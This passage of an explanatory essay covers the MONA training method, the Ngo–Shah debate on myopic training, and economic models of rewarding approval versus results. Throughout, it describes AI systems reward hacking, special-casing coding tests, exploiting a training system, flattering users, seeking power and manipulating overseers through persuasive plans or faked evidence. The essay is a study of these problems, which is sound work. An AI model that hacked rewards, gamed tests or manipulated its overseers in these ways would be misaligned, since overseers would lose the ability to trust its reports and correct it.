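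Heath then trained two simple classifiers on examples of play. One predicted the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained on this approval never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases.

Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task properly or learn to exploit mistakes in the classifiers. The pilots show that the setup works, but they don't yet show whether MONA remains safe when a trained model supplies the approval.

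### Foresight against hindsight

MONA's rule against using outcomes conflicts with the hindsight simulation that Liang and colleagues used to discourage a shopping chatbot from inventing product features. MONA would not have prevented this behavior, because the chatbot got a high rating immediately each time it invented a feature.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight ratings address sycophancy but argue that these ratings allow multi-step hacking again, citing the frozen-model experiment as an example. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it would be safer to rely on foresight and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as having AI assist the overseer.

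Despite this disagreement, the two experiments had a similar structure. In the loan experiment, an agent wrote a text, a frozen model acted on it, and the result determined the agent's score. The shopping experiment used a simulated customer in place of the frozen model. In both, the system could raise its score by influencing the recipient of its text.

The results differed because the outcomes measured different things. In the shopping experiment, a television without the required feature disappointed customers however persuasive the chatbot had been, so giving good advice was usually the best way to influence them. In the loan experiment, the measured outcome rewarded what the researchers had forbidden. The frozen-model result is therefore strong evidence against hindsight when the outcome measure is wrong, but weak evidence against it when the outcome soon shows what people care about.

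Developers often don't know which of these situations they are in. They can check a television's resolution, but an agent that runs a business for a year could produce a result that looks excellent for reasons nobody has examined. Foresight also helps less there, because few people could say in advance which of the agent's thousands of steps would be wise. The alternative that Farquhar and colleagues recommend therefore depends on how much AI assistance can improve the overseer's judgement, and the evidence from debate experiments is mixed.

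### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, and the MONA paper cites his argument. His first objection is that myopic training makes supervision much harder. A developer training a Go program in the ordinary way only has to recognise who won, but myopic training requires someone to know how good each move is when the program plays it. Ngo thought this requirement would have delayed superhuman Go by years or decades. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction than from a draft.

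Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, replied that somebody has to predict distant consequences anyway, because developers can't wait a hundred years to score an action. Shah would rather leave that prediction to people, with AI assistance, than to an agent whose idea of a good result they can't trust. In this view, the overseer and its assistants together should be more capable than the agent, though the agent could still surpass any unaided person.

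Ngo also argued that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted agent. For any approval function *A*, there is a reward function that gives an ordinary agent the same best behaviour:

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *A*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *A*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *s*′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. Suppose an action has an approval of 0.9, the best action after it has an approval of 0.8, and γ is 0.5. The equivalent reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. An ordinary agent adds the discounted value of the next step and gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, the same as the approval. If the approval reflects long-term consequences, an agent that is good at predicting those consequences will score well under either kind of training. So both may produce an agent that makes long-term plans.

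Shah agreed. But the equivalence requires a reward that subtracts the approval available at the next step, and a developer who already has the approval gains little by converting it into that reward. In the MONA experiments, ordinary training added up the scores that MONA used one at a time, and the two methods produced very different agents.

Shah's main argument for myopic training was that a small mistake in approval is less dangerous than a small mistake in a reward. In a well-known example of a mistaken reward, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles because doing so earned points. A person approving each action would have objected to the circling. Ngo answered that a person could penalise it equally well through an ordinary reward. Ngo added that if the overseer approves of whatever seems likely to achieve a goal, the agent will also learn to acquire power when that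 helps. Shah expected the overseer to disapprove of acquiring power as soon as they saw it.

Another objection is that an agent might tamper with its own training. Ngo conceded that the equivalence fails if an agent can do this, but thought that basic precautions would make tampering too difficult to discover by accident. He argued that an agent that managed it would already have wanted to tamper, so developers should concentrate on preventing that desire. This argument was plausible in 2020, but it is weaker now that models at OpenAI have exploited an internal system during training, when success could reinforce whatever first led them to look for exploits.

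Ngo's strongest objection is that an overseer's skill at prediction may leave it open to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer predicts the rest of the book in detail, reads the predicted propaganda and is persuaded by it. The overseer then gives the first paragraph a higher score, which reinforces the plan. An overseer that predicts less precisely is safe from this, but it also can't reward plans that depend on details. For example, if a rocket will need a particular bolt months after the agent orders it, an overseer that predicts only vaguely has no reason to approve the order.

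The MONA experiments support both sides of this argument. The frozen-model result confirms that approval based on where a plan actually leads can reward manipulation. But agents in the coding and loan experiments learned to do the tasks well even though approval was based on only a narrow part of what made a first step useful. Those tasks had only two steps, however, and agents that build rockets would need approval for steps whose purpose becomes clear only much later.

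Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA isn't guaranteed to prevent multi-step hacking. A step that seems good to the overseer may happen to prepare a hack, though they think an agent is much less likely to come across a dangerous plan this way than by searching for one. MONA removes one reason for multi-step hacking, but a model may also have goals that its training didn't intend, and may pursue them over many steps even though nothing rewards it for doing so.

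### Giving up Move 37

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant (move 37 of the second game). Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible for an agent trained with MONA to learn, because no overseer would have predicted its value.

Farquhar and colleagues defend this loss by noting that Go has a perfect outcome measure, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the measure is imperfect, a strange plan with a high score may be a discovery or may exploit a mistake in the scoring, and people may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up such discoveries to avoid the exploits. An agent could save some of the discoveries by explaining a surprising step before the overseer judges it, but the researchers warn that this also makes it easier to talk the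 overseer into approving a bad step.

Whether MONA is worth the lost performance depends on how much harm an undetected hack could do. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 resemble Move 37 because a proof can be valid even if no expert would have approved its early steps. MONA would therefore reduce performance there for little benefit. It is better suited to an agent that manages a power grid, where a hidden fault could be disastrous and a competent plan is usually good enough.

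In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time. They thought better monitoring would be enough, because people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They also compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Their advice depends on developers noticing hacks promptly, which OpenAI failed to do when its models exploited that internal system.

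## What economics says about rewarding judgement and rewarding results

An AI trained with MONA misses some brilliant moves because no overseer would approve them in advance. Employers face a similar trade-off when they choose between paying people for work a manager approves of and paying them for results. Economists modelled this choice mathematically long before chatbots existed, and psychologists have tested it in experiments.

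### Paid to agree

Suppose a manager needs an estimate that nobody will ever be able to check. A worker can produce a better estimate than the manager's by working harder, but needs a reason to do so. The manager can compare the report only with their own opinion, so they pay more for reports that come close to it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives workers an incentive to conform to the manager's opinion.

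In an invented example, a manager asks a worker how many weeks a project will take. The worker's research gives an estimate of 30 weeks, with a typical error of 2 weeks. The manager also has an estimate, which the worker hasn't seen, with a typical error of 6 weeks. The worker has heard a rumour that the manager's estimate is 19 weeks, and such rumours are typically wrong by 2 weeks. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the right weights depend on the squares of the typical errors, which are 4, 36 and 4.

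The rumour is weak evidence about the project itself, so an honest worker gives it a weight of

4 / (4 + 36 + 4) = 1/11

and reports 30 − (1/11) × 11 = 29 weeks. But it is strong evidence about the manager's opinion. A worker who wants to match that opinion gives the rumour a weight of

(4 + 36) / (4 + 36 + 4) = 10/11

and reports 30 − (10/11) × 11 = 20 weeks. The manager, whose own estimate is probably close to 19, takes the report as independent confirmation. Even a manager who suspects the shading can't easily undo it. Working back from 20 to the worker's research means guessing what rumour the worker heard, and a mistake of 2 weeks in that guess changes the answer by 20.

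Without the rumour, the worker's best prediction of the manager's opinion would be 30, and honesty would be the best strategy. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*, which discusses the model, therefore points out that such a manager should hide their opinion until the last moment. Managers with yes-men usually do the opposite, perhaps because their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Hiding opinions should also help with chatbots, which agreed inappropriately more often when Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave them a profile of the user. But it offers less protection during training, because a model that receives thousands of ratings can learn what raters tend to believe without knowing anything about any particular rater.

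Prendergast concludes that firms may do better without incentive pay. Without it, workers have no reason to slant their reports, but they also have no reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honest reports, so the problem comes from the kind of contract, not from rewarding judgement itself.

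Customers can create the same pressure. Government offices often use complaints to oversee their officials, and Prendergast (2003) argues in *The Limits Of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that officials may then grant requests they should refuse, to avoid a complaint. A chatbot trained on thumbs-down clicks has much the same incentive.

An adviser may give a biased recommendation even when nobody pays them to agree. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, model an adviser who knows more about several projects than the person choosing among them. The two have the same preferences about the projects, but the adviser doesn't care what the other person could gain by rejecting them all. When that option is moderately attractive, the adviser favours projects that look better, even when another would benefit both people more. Similarly, an AI agent that wants the same results as its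 overseer but needs advance approval might propose a plan that is easy to approve instead of a better one that the overseer would probably reject.

### When watching makes people conform

In the standard models, where an employer can tie pay to whatever they observe, observing more never hurts. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) found an exception for people who care about their reputations. In Prat's model, an agent is either good or bad at reading situations, and neither the agent nor the employer knows which. The employer can't write a contract that depends on results, and can only decide later whether to keep the agent. The agent only wants the employer to think they are good at reading situations.

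Prat's main example is abstract, but it fits a fund manager who either buys a company's shares or passes. Half of all managers are good, and half of all companies are winners. Before deciding, the manager gets a private signal to buy or to pass. A good manager always gets a "buy" signal for a winner, but for a loser the signal is no better than a coin toss. A bad manager's signal is always a coin toss. Out of eight typical decisions, the signals are:

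| Manager | Company | "Buy" signals | "Pass" signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Winner | 2 | 0 |
| Good | Loser | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Winner | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Loser | 1 | 1 |

Suppose investors learn only whether the decision was right. Managers who follow their signals are right in five cases out of eight, and three of those five involve a good manager. Investors are therefore 60% confident that a manager is good if the decision was right, and 33% confident if it was wrong. (Prat's draft gives 40%, apparently by mistake.) A manager who wants to look good should try to be right by following the signal.

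Now suppose investors also see what the manager did, and expect managers to follow their signals. Only a bad manager would pass on a winner, so investors who see this are certain that the manager is bad. They are 67% confident in a manager who buys a winner, and 50% confident in one who either buys or passes on a loser. A company with a "pass" signal is a loser two times in three. A manager who gets this signal can therefore expect, on average, a reputation of

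passing: 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 0% = 33%

buying: 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 67% = 56%

So the manager buys anyway. Investors can't keep expecting managers to follow their signals, and Prat proves that in this case there is no stable arrangement in which the signals influence managers' decisions. Managers are right half the time instead of five-eighths, and investors learn nothing about which managers are good.

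This happens only when one signal reflects much better on the manager than the other. If good managers also recognised at least three-quarters of losers, they would be willing to follow their signals in public. Watching managers would then do no harm and would help investors identify the good ones.

In the model, the fear of visible failure discourages conformity, so an employer who is more likely to see the consequences can watch the decision more closely without harm. Prat therefore recommends against revealing decisions before their consequences are visible, and notes that Sweden withholds documents about a public decision until the government has carried it out. Prat also cites a comparison in which pension funds, whose investors question managers about their strategy, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. This fits the model, but the two kinds of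 fund also differ in other ways.

Under advance approval, the overseer sees the action but not its consequences, which is the arrangement Prat warns against. An agent rewarded for looking competent might ignore useful information that the overseer lacks. Similarly, the agent in Lang and colleagues' example attempted an installation that would probably fail, because stopping would have looked like a hidden failure.

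But in Prat's model no action is dangerous, and the employer watches only to judge ability, whereas an overseer also reads an AI system's plans to prevent harm. An overseer could get some of this protection with less conformity by blocking harmful plans and giving all the others the same score, though the agent would then need another way to learn which of the permitted plans work.

### Strong pay for what is easy to measure

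Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argue that teachers would then spend more time on the basic skills that are tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

In the model, the worker divides effort between duties, and pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. If the measure is exact, the best bonus for each unit of measured effort is

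*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured duties, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth 10 and an extra hour on everything else is worth 15. If each tested hour displaces 0.4 of an untested hour, the best bonus is 10 − 6 = 4. If it displaces 0.8 of an hour, the formula gives 10 − 12 = −2. The school would then want to pay for lower scores, but teachers could earn that money by lowering scores deliberately, so the best it can do is pay no bonus at all. A noisy measure, or a worker who dislikes risk, makes strong incentives less attractive still.

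When extra effort on the measured duty makes the other duty easier, *d* is negative and the bonus should be larger. This is probably true of mathematics for AI systems, because sound reasoning usually helps produce the right answer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best in a more extreme case. A building contractor can spend time on finishing early, which the homeowner can measure, or on careful work, which the homeowner can't. Both are equally tiring, and a job done with no care is worthless. Up to a point, the contractor enjoys working and will divide the time however the homeowner asks. Even the smallest bonus for speed then draws all the effort away from careful work.

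Fast-food chains provide some evidence for the theory. People who run a restaurant as a franchise keep at least 90% of its sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchise owner also owns the long-term value of the business, so has a reason to protect it. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect that value. An AI agent that runs a business for its users is more like the salaried manager, unless its training also rewards it for what the business is worth later.

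Employers can also change the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should give the easily measured duties to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first. When employers can't measure the main work well, they can restrict the worker's other activities instead. Similarly, giving coding agents read-only access to tests removes one way to cheat without changing the reward.

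The theory deals less with cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve a performance rating, but they discuss manipulation of the measure only briefly. They treat it as an activity that wastes resources, so the best bonus has to balance this waste against genuine work. For coding agents that exploit their tests, manipulation is often the main problem.

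### Experiments on process and outcomes

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they make decisions, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for results. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that process accountability mostly leads to better decisions in laboratory experiments. People who have to explain their methods gather information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and are less likely to keep investing in a failing project. One exception is a study in which outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that needed more holistic judgement.

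Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to ordinary workplaces. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability didn't know which methods the evaluator preferred, so their best defence was to think carefully. Employees usually do know, and can just follow the accepted procedure. This fits Prendergast's model, in which a worker who knows nothing about the manager's opinion has no reason to distort a report. The experimenters may also have treated the process groups with more respect, for example by interviewing them about their reasoning, while they just offered some outcome groups a bonus.

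Tetlock and other researchers ran a longer and more realistic test in a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. About 1,850 people forecast the answers to as many as 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. The researchers gave everyone the same training, then randomly assigned each person to be scored on accuracy, process or an equal mixture of the two.

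Half of the process score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and reading relevant news. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of how useful each person's written reasons were. The Brier score measured accuracy by adding up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible one scores 2.

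| Scored on | Error of the group's average forecast | Readings that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The group scored on accuracy made the best forecasts, and its lead over the process group grew during the season. Among individuals, the difference was only about 0.02, and the mixed group did about as well as the accuracy group. Rewarding the habits of accurate forecasters was less effective than rewarding accuracy itself. People scored on process wrote more persuasive explanations, which helped their readers because 85% of the changes readers made were improvements. But each change helped by about the same amount whichever group wrote the explanation.

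The tournament suited outcome scoring unusually well. Results arrived about three times a month on average and were hard to dispute, and forecasters could not influence the events they predicted, such as a North Korean missile test. The researchers also tried only one version of process scoring, and a better one might have matched outcome scoring.

### Judging decisions by their luck

Even accurate records of results can mislead when chance plays a large part. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. In the bridge example, Arthur would look reckless after a collapse and sensible after a safe crossing, though the risk was 1% either way. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a similar real case, in which governments ask intelligence agencies to predict events that may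 be unpredictable, then blame them for the inevitable mistakes.

Luck is less of a problem in training an AI system than in judging a single employee, because training averages over many attempts. If crossing the bridge earns 1 when it holds and loses 1,000 when it collapses, enough attempts will teach the agent to take the detour. But if a disaster happens once in 10,000 attempts, a training run of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of never including one, and the reckless action would then never be penalised. An overseer who scored the decision in advance could penalise the risk, if they knew about it.

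### How AI systems differ from employees

In Prendergast's model, the manager's opinion is imprecise but right on average, so a worker who knows nothing about that opinion does best by being honest. An AI system may know more than any judge, including where people's judgements are consistently wrong. If managers always underestimate projects by 8 weeks, a worker who knows this and believes the project will take 30 weeks does best by reporting 22, even without hearing any rumours about the manager's opinion. In the SmartVault example, everyone who watches the faked footage makes the same mistake, so keeping the judges' opinions secret wouldn't help.

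Prat's recommendation depends on the employer seeing the true consequences. If an agent can fake them, hiding its actions from the overseer also hides the best evidence of the fraud. For example, a coding agent can get a perfect result by writing code that handles its tests as special cases, and only someone who reads the code will notice. Watching the agent may then be worthwhile even if it leads the agent to conform somewhat to what the overseer expects. In all three of the original models, the employer's goals are also fixed, so the models don't cover a chatbot that changes what its user wants.

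Employees know roughly how their pay works and decide how to respond, whereas training changes a model based on what it happens to try. An employee might exploit a badly designed bonus on the first day, while a model may miss the same trick for a whole training run. If the model does find it, training can make the trick a habit that remains after the reward is removed. Ewerhart and Schmitz's solution also assumes that the worker responds to the contract as its designer expects, which is hard to guarantee for a model in training.

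A fixed wage has no exact equivalent either. A contractor on a fixed wage still does some work, but a model that gets the same reward for everything learns nothing from it. The closest equivalent is to start with a model that already behaves reasonably well and train it only lightly on the measure. Gao and colleagues' results support this, because the true score in their experiments rose at first and fell only with further optimisation.

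Developers can also compare copies of one model that have different beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. Employers have no equivalent, because they can't rerun an employee's career under a different bonus scheme to see which habits the bonus caused.
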